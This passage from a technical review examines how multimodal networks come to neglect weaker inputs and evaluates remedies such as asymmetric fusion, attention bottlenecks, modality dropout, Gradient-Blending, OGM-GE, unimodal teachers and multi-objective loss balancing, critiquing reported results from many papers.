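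| BERT, VideoMAE | 70.2% | 61.3% | 69.4% | 73.2% |
| BERT, PE-Core | 70.2% | 63.5% | 72.0% | 74.7% |
| E5, VideoMAE | 74.9% | 56.4% | 72.4% | 76.9% |
| E5, PE-Core | 74.9% | 55.3% | 74.3% | 78.1% |

With E5 and VideoMAE, the text pathway's accuracy fell from 74.9% to 56.4%. Under IAF it stayed at 74.9%, but it had to, because the features and classifier are exactly those of the text-only model. The unchanged accuracy is therefore not experimental evidence that the design works.

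The drop under symmetric fusion is also hard to interpret, because that model's single shared classifier was trained on all the pathways together and never had to work from the text pathway alone. The paper's appendix acknowledges this possible mismatch. A plot of the text features showed a broadly similar layout in both models, though the symmetric model made many more errors on them.

The video pathway probably absorbed some of the text information. Video features from PE-Core reached only 45.6% alone, but the video pathway reached 69.7% after symmetric fusion with E5. That is higher than the 65.9% that IAF achieved with sound and video but no text. A model can therefore have a weak text pathway and still use the text well. The fused accuracies support this, since the configuration with the weakest text pathway (55.3%) was the most accurate of the four symmetric models.

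Comparing the fused model with text alone gives a fairer estimate of the harm. Symmetric fusion with E5 scored 2.5 points below text alone when combined with VideoMAE and 0.5 points below with PE-Core. These shortfalls matter because the fused models had two extra inputs, but they are far smaller than the 18.5-point drop in the isolated pathway.

IAF beat symmetric fusion by 2.7 to 4.6 points on MultiHuSE, and the difference was statistically significant with PE-Core. The advantage mostly disappeared on MUStARD, a set of sitcom clips labelled for sarcasm, where sound and video are the strongest inputs. Using E5 with PE-Core, IAF scored 83.3% and symmetric fusion scored 82.5%. When VideoMAE replaced PE-Core, the scores were 79.4% and 79.9%. These differences are well within the variation between test folds.

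It isn't clear that selective attention produces the gains. One ablation combines only text and video, so the video features have a single key to attend to and its attention weight is always 1. This version still reached 76.6%, compared with 74.9% for text alone. Averaging the predictions of separate models reached only 71.5% with all three inputs, so the way IAF trains and combines its pathways seems to matter. A useful control would keep the frozen text classifier and replace the attention in the other pathways with a linear layer.

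IAF also requires the designer to know in advance which input is strongest. That ranking depends on the encoders as well as the task, and it may be wrong for individual examples. For example, a line may be funny only because of how the actor delivers it.

### Narrow channels between inputs

Another approach restricts how much information can pass between the inputs. *Attention Bottlenecks for Multimodal Fusion* (Nagrani et al., 2021) introduced a few extra feature vectors called bottleneck tokens. In each fusion layer, video features attend only to each other and to the bottleneck tokens, and sound features do the same, so information can pass between video and sound only through these tokens. Each input produces its own updated copy of the tokens, and the model averages the two copies before the next layer.

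The main benefit of the bottleneck is that it requires less computation. Full attention compares every video patch with every patch of the sound's spectrogram, while the bottleneck model usually passes information between them through just four tokens. When the inputs interacted from the first layer, the bottleneck model scored over two points higher than full cross-attention on AudioSet, a collection of YouTube clips, with less than half the computation. The advantage disappeared when the inputs interacted only in the last few layers.

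A bottleneck limits how much information passes between the sound and video streams, but it doesn't control which input the model relies on. The sound stream can keep its own information without sending it through the bottleneck. Each stream also has its own classification token, and the model averages the scores from the two. If sound alone fits the training labels, the sound stream can supply confident scores while the video stream contributes little, so the bottleneck doesn't prevent gradient starvation.

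The width of the channel did not matter much either, as results with 4, 36, 64, 256 and 1,024 tokens were all within half a point of each other. On VGGSound, the model scored 64.1% with both inputs, compared with 52.3% with sound alone and 51.2% with video alone. But the two inputs are almost equally strong on that dataset and combining them improves accuracy a lot, so training on it favors using both.

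*DCER* (Wang and Qin, 2026) uses a stricter bottleneck to predict sentiment from text, sound and video. Four learned queries read the features of all three inputs, and the prediction depends only on their outputs. Wang and Qin state that each query "must attend to all modalities" and that this prevents shortcuts.

Their formula is an ordinary softmax, which doesn't impose that requirement. Every weight is above zero, but training can make it very small. If a query gives one text feature a score of 10 and one sound feature a score of 0, the sound receives a weight of about 0.00005. All four queries could draw almost entirely on text. Forcing the information through fewer vectors might even encourage this, since training may favor using the limited space for the input that predicts best.

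On CMU-MOSI, a set of film-review videos, the model classified sentiment into seven levels with 51.6% accuracy using all inputs and 51.0% using text alone. Adding sound and video to text reduced its average error from 0.693 to 0.669, but adding only sound reduced it further, to 0.636. Sound and video may add little on this dataset, as the results from Kontras's team suggested, so these small differences don't prove that the model neglects them. But the differences also don't support the claim that the bottleneck forces the model to integrate its inputs.

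The results with missing inputs are also inconclusive. At a missing rate of 90%, one of the paper's tables lists 49.3% accuracy for the three-input model, while others list about 20% for the full system.

### Telling a model where to look

VQA-CP showed how much visual question answering models relied on the wording of questions. Attention did not prevent this, since SAN, which attends over the image, lost as much accuracy on VQA-CP as the question-only model. Researchers then tried to train attention to focus on the right part of the image, using examples of where people look.

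The training signal came from human attention maps, made by having people answer questions about blurred photos and sharpen only the parts they needed to see. *Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) measured how strongly each image region influenced the model's score for the correct answer, and penalised the model when its ranking of the regions disagreed with the human map. *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering* (SCR; Wu and Mooney, 2019) penalised the model when an important region supported a wrong answer more strongly than the right one. Both methods supervise the influence of image regions. This is a stronger requirement than matching the attention weights, because a model can attend to a region without using it.

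Both methods substantially raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested the obvious explanation, that the models had learned to look in the right places. They repeated the training with maps that highlighted irrelevant regions, and again with random maps. Accuracy improved by about as much as it did with the human maps, whereas most of the benefit should have disappeared if the content of the maps mattered.

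Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the extra penalties worked as regularisation, stopping the model from fitting the training answers too closely. On VQA-CP, anything that weakens the language prior can raise the score, even if the model learns nothing new about the image. They then dropped the maps and achieved similar gains with a simple penalty that pushed down the scores of all answers, including correct ones.

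Their result shows that higher accuracy on VQA-CP can't establish that human maps improve a model's use of images, though it doesn't rule out that they sometimes do. A study that supervises attention needs a control with irrelevant maps and a direct test of whether changing the highlighted region changes the answer.

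## Modality dropout

Cross-attention leaves a network free to rely on one input. Modality dropout removes that option for part of the training by hiding a whole input at random, so the network sometimes has to answer from the others. The name comes from ordinary dropout, which switches off individual units at random to reduce overfitting. For each training example, the procedure is:

1. Draw at random which inputs to keep.
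2. Replace each removed input, or its features, with a fixed blank, usually zeros.
3. Compute the loss and update the parameters as usual.

With independent masks, each input is removed or kept by a separate random draw. If each of two inputs has a 0.3 chance of removal, the network receives both inputs 49% of the time, each one alone 21% of the time, and neither 9% of the time. The examples with neither input can teach it only how common each answer is.

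Exclusive masks remove at most one input, so no example loses all its inputs. Caruso, Guarrasi and Soda (2026) use them in *Resilient Vision-Tabular Multimodal Learning under Modality Missingness* to train a model on chest X-rays and clinical data. When a patient has both, training hides one of them with 30% probability, so the model receives both 70% of the time and each alone 15% of the time. A dropout rate of 0.3 can therefore produce quite different training data depending on the type of mask.

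At a fixed dropout rate, the network receives the full set of inputs less often as the number of inputs grows. With five inputs, each dropped independently at a rate of 0.3, it receives all five in only 17% of training examples.

### What it does for a starved encoder

In the workshop where colour and height are redundant, the error signal for both encoders fell to 0.018 once colour alone had brought the score to 4. Suppose training now hides inputs at random, and a hidden input adds nothing to the score. When colour is missing and the height encoder has learned nothing yet, the score is 0 and the error signal is back at 0.5. With independent masks at a rate of 0.3, the height encoder's average signal is

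0.49 × 0.018 + 0.21 × 0.5 ≈ 0.114

This is about six times the signal without dropout. The colour encoder's average falls to 0.013, so the two encoders no longer learn from the same signal. The result depends heavily on which input training hides:

| What training hides | Both visible | Colour alone | Height alone | Height encoder's average signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.018 |
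| Each input independently, rate 0.3 | 49% | 21% | 21% | 0.114 |
| One input at most, 30% of the time | 70% | 15% | 15% | 0.088 |
| Only colour, 30% of the time | 70% | 0% | 30% | 0.163 |
| Only height, 30% of the time | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0.013 |

Modality dropout helps the neglected encoder most when it hides only the dominant input, but the designer has to know which input will dominate. Hiding only the neglected input makes starvation worse, because its encoder misses some updates and the remaining updates are as weak as before.

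### Gestures

Neverova, Wolf and colleagues (2015) introduced the method in *ModDrop*, for a network that recognises 20 Italian gestures from video of each hand, body pose and sound. They first trained a separate pathway for each input, then joined the pathways and continued training while hiding each input 10% of the time, independently of the others. They would ideally have minimised the sum of the losses for every possible subset of inputs, which random hiding approximates by training on one subset at a time.

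These are the accuracies with and without ModDrop:

| Inputs at test time | Without ModDrop | With ModDrop |
|---|---|---|
| All | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| No body pose | 38.4% | 92.8% |
| No sound | 84.1% | 92.6% |
| No hand video | 53.1% | 73.3% |

The other inputs held enough information to identify most gestures without the body pose. The 38.4% arose because the shared layers had come to depend on the pose and had never been trained with a blank input in its place. It isn't evidence of undertrained encoders, since every pathway had already learned to classify gestures by itself. ModDrop corrected the problem and made almost no difference when every sensor worked.

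Neverova's team also analysed a single-layer network. They found that, to a first approximation, ModDrop adds a term that lowers the loss when two inputs push the score in the same direction. This term averages to zero if the inputs are independent and centred on zero, but if they are correlated, as colour and height are in the redundant workshop, it pulls their weights into agreement.

The approximation is accurate only when each input contributes little to the score. For the starved height encoder, it gives an average signal of 0.027 instead of 0.114, so it badly understates the effect of dropout where starvation is severe.

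### Speech, and a bias that dropout creates

Speech recognisers that also use video of the speaker's lips must handle missing video, since speakers turn away and connections drop frames. *A Study of Dropout-Induced Modality Bias on Robustness to Missing Video Frames* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) traces dropout in this field to a 2019 system that hid individual frames during training. AV-HuBERT, a 2022 model, instead hid the entire video or the entire soundtrack of an utterance.

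Dai's team worked with recordings of Mandarin speakers in rooms with a television on, where people often talked over each other. Sound is the dominant input for this task, and most of their experiments hid only video frames. The table gives the percentage of characters the systems got wrong:

| Training | Full video | Half the frames missing | No video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 25.1 | 25.1 | 25.1 |
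| Sound and video, no dropout | 21.1 | 25.6 | 26.7 |
| Frames hidden in half the examples | 21.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Frames hidden in every example | 23.3 | 24.3 | 25.9 |

Without dropout, a recogniser that lost half its video frames did slightly worse than one that had never used video. Dropout helped with this, but it also made full video less useful. When frames were hidden in every training example, full video reduced the error by only 1.9 points compared with sound alone, down from 4.0 points without dropout. The heavier dropout also did no better than the lighter version when all the video was missing.

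Dai and colleagues argue that hiding video teaches the model to rely too much on sound. As the dropout rate rose, the model's transcripts and internal features became more like those of the sound-only recogniser. This fits the last row of the earlier table, since hiding only the neglected input further weakens its encoder's signal.

However, the poor result with frames hidden in every example may have another cause. That model was never trained on complete video, so the complete videos at test time differed from its training data. The model trained on complete video in half its examples lost only 0.6 points.

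Hiding both inputs did not solve the problem either. Dai and colleagues reran the AV-HuBERT scheme and one that hides only the whole video. With full video, the error rates were 22.0% and 22.1%, both higher than without dropout.

Their own remedy adds distillation. A teacher model, trained on complete recordings, processes the full video while the student receives the same recording with frames missing. The student learns to produce internal features close to the teacher's, which keeps it from drifting towards the features of a sound-only model. With full video, the error fell to 21.1%, compared with 21.5% for a student with the same starting point but no distillation. With half the frames missing, it was 22.8%, lower than with either kind of dropout in the table.

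Without video, the distilled model still made slightly more errors than the sound-only recogniser, 25.5% against 25.1%. Adding a small set of extra weights that switch on when there is no video reduced the error rate to 24.9%.

### A robot policy built around dropout

The most ambitious claims for modality dropout in robotics come from Tang and colleagues' paper on DIPOLE, a policy trained on colour images and point clouds. The first version, from November 2025, called the policy Visual-Geometry Diffusion Policy. DIPOLE starts with a random sequence of actions for the arm and removes the noise step by step, guided by the fused features.

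The dropout rate is 0.2. The revised paper's equation masks the two inputs independently, which would leave both visible 64% of the time, but its text describes hiding one branch at a time.

The 18 simulated tasks are six manipulation tasks at three levels of difficulty. The scene is fixed at the easiest level, the materials and table position vary at the middle level, and the camera position also varies at the hardest. DIPOLE learned each task from 100 demonstrations and succeeded in 65% of trials on average, compared with 33% for the best of six other policies. Its success rate barely changed with difficulty, at 68%, 64% and 64%, while a colour-only policy's rate fell from 46% at the easiest level to 17% and 19% at the other two. The exception was stacking cubes, where DIPOLE succeeded 3% of the time and the colour-only policy 10%.

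On a real arm, the margins over the colour-only policy were smaller:

| Task | DIPOLE | Colour only | Point cloud only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick butter from a cluttered table | 100% | 84% | 12% |
| Pick up a bottle | 22% | 18% | 1% |
| Pour cereal | 100% | 88% | 80% |
| Insert a plug | 36% | 25% | 0% |

The bottle test covered 143 positions and the other tests had 25 trials each, so most of these gaps are differences of a few attempts. DIPOLE did better in every comparison, but none of them isolates the effect of dropout.

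That evidence comes from one simulated task, closing a box. Tang's team removed or replaced one component at a time and measured success in scenes like those in training and in new ones. Each cell below gives the two rates in that order:

| Policy | Easiest level | Middle level | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DIPOLE | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.94 / 0.95 | 0.95 / 0.95 |
| Without modality dropout | 0.86 / 0.80 | 0.70 / 0.67 | 0.95 / 0.93 |
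| Without the residual path | 0.76 / 0.82 | 0.52 / 0.52 | 0.94 / 0.86 |
| Concatenation instead of attention | 0.80 / 0.76 | 0.87 / 0.86 | 0.69 / 0.66 |
| Early fusion instead of attention | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.46 / 0.40 |
| Colour only | 0.81 / 0.52 | 0.40 / 0.20 | 0.42 / 0.32 |
| Point cloud only | 0.82 / 0.60 | 0.73 / 0.77 | 0.82 / 0.38 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that without dropout the policy collapses onto whichever input is stronger. The results at the middle level support this: the policy without dropout scored 0.70 and 0.67, close to the point-cloud policy's 0.73 and 0.77. At the easiest level, it matched the better single-input policy only in familiar scenes. In new scenes it scored 0.80, well above the better single-input policy's 0.60.

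The results at the hardest level contradict the claim. Without dropout, the policy scored 0.95 and 0.93, while neither single-input policy scored above 0.82 and 0.38, respectively. Restoring dropout added at most two points, which could be chance with about 100 trials per figure. This may be because varying the camera and scene already stops colour from being an easy shortcut, but the experiment doesn't test this.

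The table also shows that dropout was not the only useful part of the design on this task. Averaged over the six conditions, performance fell by 14 points without dropout, 19 when concatenation replaced attention, and 22 without the residual path.

The early-fusion result is hard to explain as collapse. The paper's appendix compares it to the point-cloud policy, but that policy scored 0.82 at the easiest level, where early fusion scored zero. A network that had collapsed onto either input should still close the box most of the time. A score of zero suggests that this version failed to train properly or had a fault, so the result is weak evidence about early fusion.

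The attention layer's contribution is also unclear. If each query has only one key, as the single-vector encoders suggest, the layer can't do the "soft cross-modal routing" that, according to the paper, picks the more reliable cue. Features from several time steps could supply more keys, but the paper doesn't specify whether the model uses them. Some of the advantage over concatenation may therefore come from the residual path or the extra learned weights.

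### Hiding captions

MiMIC (Li et al., April 2026) trains a system to search collections of images and text. Training randomly removes the captions that come with images, since these are the dominant input. A second technique, single-modality mix-in, blends some of the image-only or text-only encoding into the fused one, which gives each encoder a more direct training signal.

They tested these on two datasets, WebQA+ and EVQA+, and also applied the same training to Marvel, the system whose neglect of images they had exposed. The table shows the percentage of relevant items that appeared in the top 100 results:

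| System | WebQA+ | EVQA+ |
|---|---|---|
| MiMIC | 73.1 | 71.1 |
| MiMIC without caption dropout | 67.8 | 63.6 |
| MiMIC without mix-in | 73.0 | 68.5 |
| Marvel, original training | 68.1 | 59.6 |
| Marvel, MiMIC's training | 71.8 | 68.3 |

Caption dropout mattered more than mix-in on both datasets. The Marvel rows suggest that the training method also mattered more than the new architecture. The training method raised Marvel's results by 3.8 and 8.8 points, and MiMIC scored only 1.2 and 2.8 points higher than the improved Marvel.

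Half of the images in both tests lacked captions, so for a model trained only on captioned images, many searches involved inputs unlike those it was trained on. Part of the improvement must come from learning to handle missing captions, so the gains don't show how much better the systems use images when captions are present. Separate scores on captioned images for models trained with and without dropout would show whether the fused encoding had also improved.

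Removing every caption during training also hurt performance. For searches involving images, the best results came from keeping between a quarter and three quarters of the captions. Li and colleagues suggest that captions help the model connect images to the meaning of text, which it can't learn to do without training on the two together.

### The cost of serving every combination

Modality dropout trains one set of parameters to handle different combinations of inputs, and the best parameters for one combination may be wrong for another. Suppose colour and height always agree with each other but indicate the correct push only 90% of the time. The model should be 90% confident whether it sees one input or both. If it adds a score from each input, scores that are right for one input alone give too large a total when both are present. With independent masks at a rate of 0.3, training produces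 a compromise in which the model is 80% confident with one input and 94% with both.

A more flexible fusion layer could learn to adjust for a missing input if it has enough capacity and can detect that the input is missing. This may partly explain why dropout hurt performance considerably in some experiments and not at all in others.

If the designer knows which sensor will be missing, training for every combination of inputs can be wasteful. In *Input Dropout for Spatially Aligned Modalities*, de Blois, Garon and colleagues (2020) trained networks to classify objects from colour and depth, then tested them on colour alone. A network trained only on colour reached 47.5%. Their version of ModDrop, which used a separate branch for each input, did worse, at 44.3%. Hiding only the depth channels in half of the training examples gave 49.5%.

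That gain is small compared with the 58.9% that a network achieved with both inputs at test time. Training with depth slightly improved the use of colour, but it didn't make up for the missing depth input.

### What a blank means

Replacing a dropped input with zeros is reasonable when the input is centred on zero, because zero is then its average. In the controller that computes 2c + 0.5(h − 20), a height of zero would mean an impossibly short block. Dropout can teach a network to recognise such a value as a sign that the sensor is missing, but this helps only if the network receives the same value when the real sensor fails. Training on blanks doesn't prepare a network for a camera that freezes and keeps sending a plausible picture.

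When Neverova and colleagues corrupted the gesture network's body pose input with heavy noise instead of removing it, ModDrop raised accuracy only from 93.3% to 94.3%. Noise had reduced accuracy far less than removal had, so there was much less to recover. But the network was still vulnerable to noise after training with blanked-out inputs.

Zeros cause a further problem in attention layers, because a blank key still receives weight. Suppose a query scores 2 against one visible key and 0 against three blank ones. The softmax gives the visible key a weight of e² / (e² + 3), or 71%, and splits the remaining 29% among the blank keys. If the blank keys' values are zero, the layer outputs the visible features scaled down to 71% of their size.

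Caruso's team avoids this by adding the logarithm of the mask to the scores. The logarithm of 1 is 0, which leaves the scores of visible keys unchanged, while the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, which gives missing keys a weight of exactly zero, so the visible keys share all of the weight. A similar step stops missing features from acting as queries.

With this masking, performance stayed stable when up to 75% of the training patients lacked one input. A simpler model that filled the gaps with zeros did much worse as more patients lacked clinical data. The two models also had different fusion modules, and the ablations varied the masking and the fusion but did not remove dropout, so how much dropout contributed to the benefit is unknown.

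### When one input alone says nothing

In the XOR workshop, dropout gives the neglected encoder no useful signal. Height alone doesn't predict the push, so when colour is hidden, the errors from individual examples pull the height encoder in opposite directions and cancel out. With independent masks at a rate of 0.3, 51% of the examples have at least one input hidden and so provide no information about the rule. The model can still learn the rule from the other 49%, so dropout mainly slows learning.

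The image might also contain a cue that agrees with the correct push during training but not later, as in the experiment by Kontras's team. When both inputs are visible, this cue lowers the loss and weakens the signal for learning the XOR rule. When the image is hidden, height alone is uninformative. Dropout never forces the network to combine the inputs, so it doesn't favor the XOR rule over the shortcut.

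This fits the single-layer analysis of ModDrop, where the extra term vanishes for independent inputs, as colour and height are in the XOR workshop.

### Robust to a missing input, but not using both

A network can pass every missing-input test and still ignore one input when both are available. In the redundant workshop, it could use colour whenever colour is visible and height only when colour is missing. Its loss would be close to zero on every example with at least one input, so dropout would not correct this. If a smudge on the lens later made red blocks look blue, the network would use the wrong colour even though the height sensor still worked. A conflict test would reveal that the network ignores height when colour is available.

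Dropout makes input ablation easier to interpret, because the model has already seen blanked inputs in training. Chavan, Chittawar and colleagues (2025) used exclusive masks to train a system that recognises a particular object, such as one chair among several, from colour and depth (*Towards Global Localization Using Multi-Modal Object-Instance Re-Identification*). Its mean average precision, which is higher when correct matches rank near the top, was 75.2 with both inputs, 61.4 with depth blanked and 64.1 with colour blanked.

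The system had trained on blanks like these, so the drops are good evidence that it used both inputs. Chavan and colleagues infer that the colour and depth pathways exchange information effectively, but this doesn't follow, because averaging the outputs of two separate models can also beat either one. They also don't report results for a version trained without dropout, so the scores can't show whether dropout was responsible.

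DIPOLE's results are a stronger hint of joint use of the inputs. In four of the simulated settings, where the task was to pick out a can of soup or tomato sauce, the colour-only and point-cloud-only policies succeeded at most 1% of the time, while DIPOLE averaged 72%. A policy that had collapsed onto one input would be unlikely to do that. But Tang and colleagues didn't run a version without dropout in those settings, and they didn't test the trained policy with either input removed.

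## Rebalancing losses and gradients between inputs

Modality dropout hides inputs from the network. Other methods show it every input but change how strongly each one drives the training. Many of them respond to a result that Wang, Tran and Feiszli reported in *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?* (2019). They trained networks to recognise 400 kinds of human action in Kinetics, a collection of about 260,000 video clips. The inputs were colour video, sound and optical flow, which records how each part of the picture moves between frames. In every combination, the joint network was less accurate than the best of its inputs alone:

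| Inputs | Joint network | Best single input |
|---|---|---|
| Video and sound | 71.4% | 72.6% (video) |
| Video and flow | 71.3% | 72.6% (video) |
| Sound and flow | 58.3% | 62.1% (flow) |
| All three | 70.0% | 72.6% (video) |

A joint network could match the video-only network by giving the other inputs zero weight, so its lower accuracy comes from how it is trained. The joint network for video and sound fitted its training clips better than the video-only network did, but it made more errors on new clips. Wang and colleagues give two causes for this overfitting. The joint network has nearly twice as many parameters, so it can memorise more. The inputs also overfit at different rates, with sound the fastest and video the slowest, so no single training schedule suits them all. Ordinary dropout raised the joint network's accuracy only to 72.9%, and training the encoders separately beforehand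 didn't help.

This explanation differs from gradient starvation, but the two can occur together if the network memorises the soundtracks first. Joint training sometimes does better than training on one input. On a subset of AudioSet, where the labels describe sounds, the joint network's mean average precision was 36.5, compared with 29.1 for sound alone and 22.1 for video alone. *Confidence Falls Short* (2026) still lists joint models that do worse than single-input ones as an open problem in some settings.

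### Gradient-Blending

Wang's team attached a separate classifier to each encoder and trained on a weighted sum of losses:

w(video) × L(video) + w(sound) × L(sound) + w(joint) × L(joint)

The video loss stays high until video alone predicts the label, so a good prediction from sound can't eliminate the video encoder's gradient. The weights are chosen by training each classifier for a few epochs from the same starting point, then measuring the drop in held-out loss (G) and the growth in overfitting (O), which is the increase in the gap between held-out and training loss. Each weight is proportional to G/O².

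Suppose all the losses start at 6.0, about what guessing among 400 classes gives:

| Classifier | Training loss | Held-out loss | G | O | G/O² | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.00 | 0.64 |
| Sound | 3.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.125 | 0.04 |
| Joint | 2.6 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.02 | 0.32 |

The joint classifier does as well as the video classifier on held-out data but gets half as much weight because it overfits more. The actual weights on Kinetics were similar, at 0.630 for video, 0.014 for sound and 0.356 for the joint loss. They raised accuracy to 74.7%, and recomputing them during training raised it to 75.8%. Equal weights gave only 70.8%, so adding the extra losses was not enough by itself.

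The formula gives the best weights for one small training step if overfitting in the different gradients is uncorrelated. It can give too much weight to a classifier that has barely started learning. If G and O are both 0.1, G/O² is 10, five times the value for video in the example. Gradient-Blending also isn't designed to use the inputs equally, and it gave sound hardly any weight on Kinetics.

### Slowing the dominant encoder

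Peng and colleagues, who derived the shared error signal for sound and video, proposed a method called OGM-GE in the same 2022 paper. For each batch of examples, it adds up the probabilities that sound alone gives to the correct classes and divides by the same total for video. If this ratio ρ is above 1, the size of the sound encoder's training step is multiplied by

1 − tanh(αρ)

where α sets the strength of the correction and tanh rises from 0 towards 1. With α = 0.5 and ρ = 2, the sound encoder takes steps 24% as large as usual, while the video encoder's steps stay the same. The method also adds random noise to the gradients, which is meant to help the network generalise.

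Slowing the sound encoder's learning delays the point at which sound has removed most of the error, but it adds no new training signal for video. In the workshop where colour and height are redundant, a colour encoder that learns at a quarter of its usual speed takes about four times as long to bring the score to 4, so the height encoder has more time to learn.

Balancing may make the dominant encoder worse. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* reports that on VGGSound, OGM-GE raised video-branch accuracy from 15.4% to 22.0% but lowered sound-branch accuracy from 42.8% to 32.5%. Joint accuracy rose by only 1.3 points. *Asymmetric Reinforcing against Multi-modal Representation Bias* (2025) found that most balancing methods lose accuracy on the dominant input during training.

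### Single-input teachers

Gradient starvation predicts that an encoder can learn much less in joint training than it would alone, where it gets its full training signal. *Improving Multi-Modal Learning with Uni-Modal Teachers* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports this pattern on VGGSound. The joint network classified 99.9% of its training clips correctly, but a probe on its video encoder classified only 34.7% of them correctly. An encoder trained on video alone reached 99.5%.

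Their method first trains a teacher network on each input. It then trains a new joint network on

fused loss + λ × (sum over inputs of ‖teacher's features − encoder's features‖²)

The second term keeps training each encoder even after the fused prediction is accurate. Each encoder's teacher receives the same input as the encoder, so the encoder can learn information that the other input lacks. In the distillation that Chaudhuri's team used, an encoder instead copies features from a different input.

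These are the accuracies on test clips:

| Training | Probe on sound encoder | Probe on video encoder | Joint network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fusion | 43.5% | 15.9% | 49.5% |
| Gradient-Blending | 44.4% | 16.9% | 50.4% |
| Sound teacher only | 46.3% | 9.0% | 48.8% |
| Video teacher only | 40.8% | 24.5% | 49.6% |
| Both teachers | 46.7% | 24.8% | 53.5% |

Strengthening one encoder weakened the other, which is good evidence that the two compete. Gradient-Blending barely improved the video encoder, so the method's gain probably came mostly from less overfitting.

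Much simpler methods achieved part of the improvement. A new classifier on top of separately trained encoders reached 50.8%, and modality dropout reached 51.4%. The benefit may be smaller for pretrained encoders. When Du and colleagues labelled indoor scenes from colour and depth, the teachers added 1.9 points to a network trained from scratch but 0.7 to one that started from encoders pretrained on ImageNet. Teachers also can't supply synergy, because each one receives only one input.

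### Taking turns, and when to stop

MLA (2023) and ReconBoost (2024) update the encoders in turn instead of together, which reduces interference between the inputs. *Improving Multimodal Learning via Imbalanced Learning* (Wei, Luo and Luo, 2025) found that MLA raised accuracy from 58.8% to 73.2% on CREMA-D, a common benchmark of 7,442 clips in which actors express six emotions with face and voice.

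*Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion*, the September 2025 study that sets each encoder's strength before joint training, gives an explicit rule for taking turns. Every five epochs, it estimates the synergy between the inputs and the unique information that each one carries about the label. It then applies two rules:

- If one input's unique information exceeds the other's by more than a set ratio, pause its encoder and train the other one.
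- If synergy falls below a set fraction of its highest value so far, start joint training.

To see how much the starting point matters, the researchers tried 25 combinations of separate training on CREMA-D. The table shows the accuracy after joint training, with the epochs of separate sound training in the rows and those of separate video training in the columns:

| Sound epochs | Video 1 | Video 50 | Video 100 | Video 150 | Video 200 |
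|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.5% | 76.6% | 80.4% | 80.5% | 81.7% |
| 5 | 60.1% | 77.3% | 81.3% | 83.1% | 83.0% |
| 10 | 60.9% | 77.8% | 80.4% | 80.8% | 81.0% |
| 20 | 60.1% | 74.7% | 77.3% | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| 25 | 59.7% | 74.9% | 76.9% | 77.6% | 76.9% |

Video learns more slowly than sound on this dataset, and most of the gain came from giving video a head start. More training in total may explain some of that gain, but it can't explain all of it, because extending the sound training from 5 epochs to 25 lowered accuracy by 5.5 points when video was trained for 150.

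The automatic rules reached 83.5% without a grid search. Pausing the stronger encoder doesn't seem essential, since removing that rule worked as well as the best ratio the researchers tried. The timing of the switch mattered more, but it relies on an uncertain estimate of synergy. For one pair of encoders, the study's fast method gave 0.56 bits and a slower standard solver gave 0.30.

Balancing methods did not improve results after this preparation. In a separate comparison, plain joint training reached 84.3%, while adding OGM-GE, MMPareto or ReconBoost lowered this to between 83.2% and 83.7%.

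### Finding a step that lowers every loss

Once each input has its own loss, the losses can conflict, because a step that improves the fused prediction may make the video classifier worse. Multi-objective methods look for a step that lowers both. Let g₁ be the gradient of the fused loss and g₂ that of the video loss, both for the video encoder's parameters. One solution is the shortest vector of the form αg₁ + (1 − α)g₂, where

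α = (‖g₂‖² − g₁·g₂) / ‖g₁ − g₂‖²

with α cut off at 0 and 1. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Multimodal Learning with Dispersive and Anchoring Regularization*, give this formula for two other training objectives. MMPareto (2024) uses the same general approach for conflicts between fused and single-input losses.

Suppose the encoder has two parameters, and the gradients are g₁ = (3, −1) for the fused loss and g₂ = (−1, 1) for the video loss. Their sum is (2, 0). A small step in the opposite direction lowers the fused loss at a rate of 6, the dot product of the sum with g₁, but raises the video loss at a rate of 2. The formula gives α = 0.3 and the vector (0.2, 0.4), which lowers both losses at a rate of 0.2, so the fused loss falls much more slowly than it does with the sum. The guarantee holds only for small steps and only on the examples used to compute the gradients.

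Avoiding harm to any loss doesn't ensure that the slower input catches up. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* applied an older method of this kind, MGDA, to CREMA-D. The sound branch reached 60.8%, but the video branch reached only 26.3%, probably because the shortest mixture favours small gradients and an input the network has already learned tends to have a small one.

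The paper's own method, MIMO, gives priority to the input that is doing worst. For each input, it computes the gap between the current loss and the lowest loss that input could reach alone. Each encoder then follows

gradient of fused loss + λσ × gradient of its own loss

where σ is a softmax over the gaps, after dividing each by a constant μ. If the gaps are 0.1 for sound and 0.5 for video, μ = 0.1 gives video 98% of the extra weight, while μ = 1 gives it only 60%. Larger values of μ worked worse in the experiments, as one would expect if the priority matters.

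MIMO reached 76.0% on CREMA-D, compared with 60.3% for plain fusion and 65.5% for an equally weighted sum of the losses. Stronger branches don't explain its lead over equal weighting, because the sound branch was less accurate with MIMO (55.6% against 58.8%) and the video branches were about equally accurate. The benefit must come from how the branches work together, or from other effects of the larger weight on single-input losses.

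### Why equal use can be the wrong target

Suppose two sensors measure the same distance with independent errors that average zero. The variance of the errors is 1 for the first sensor and 4 for the second. If an estimate gives the first sensor weight w and the second 1 − w, its error variance is

w² × 1 + (1 − w)² × 4

This is smallest when the weights are inversely proportional to the variances, at 0.8 and 0.2:

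| Weight on first sensor | Weight on second sensor | Error variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 |

Weighting the two sensors equally gives a worse estimate than ignoring the noisier one, but the best estimate still gives the noisier one a small weight. This assumes that the sensors' errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the noisier sensor is zero.

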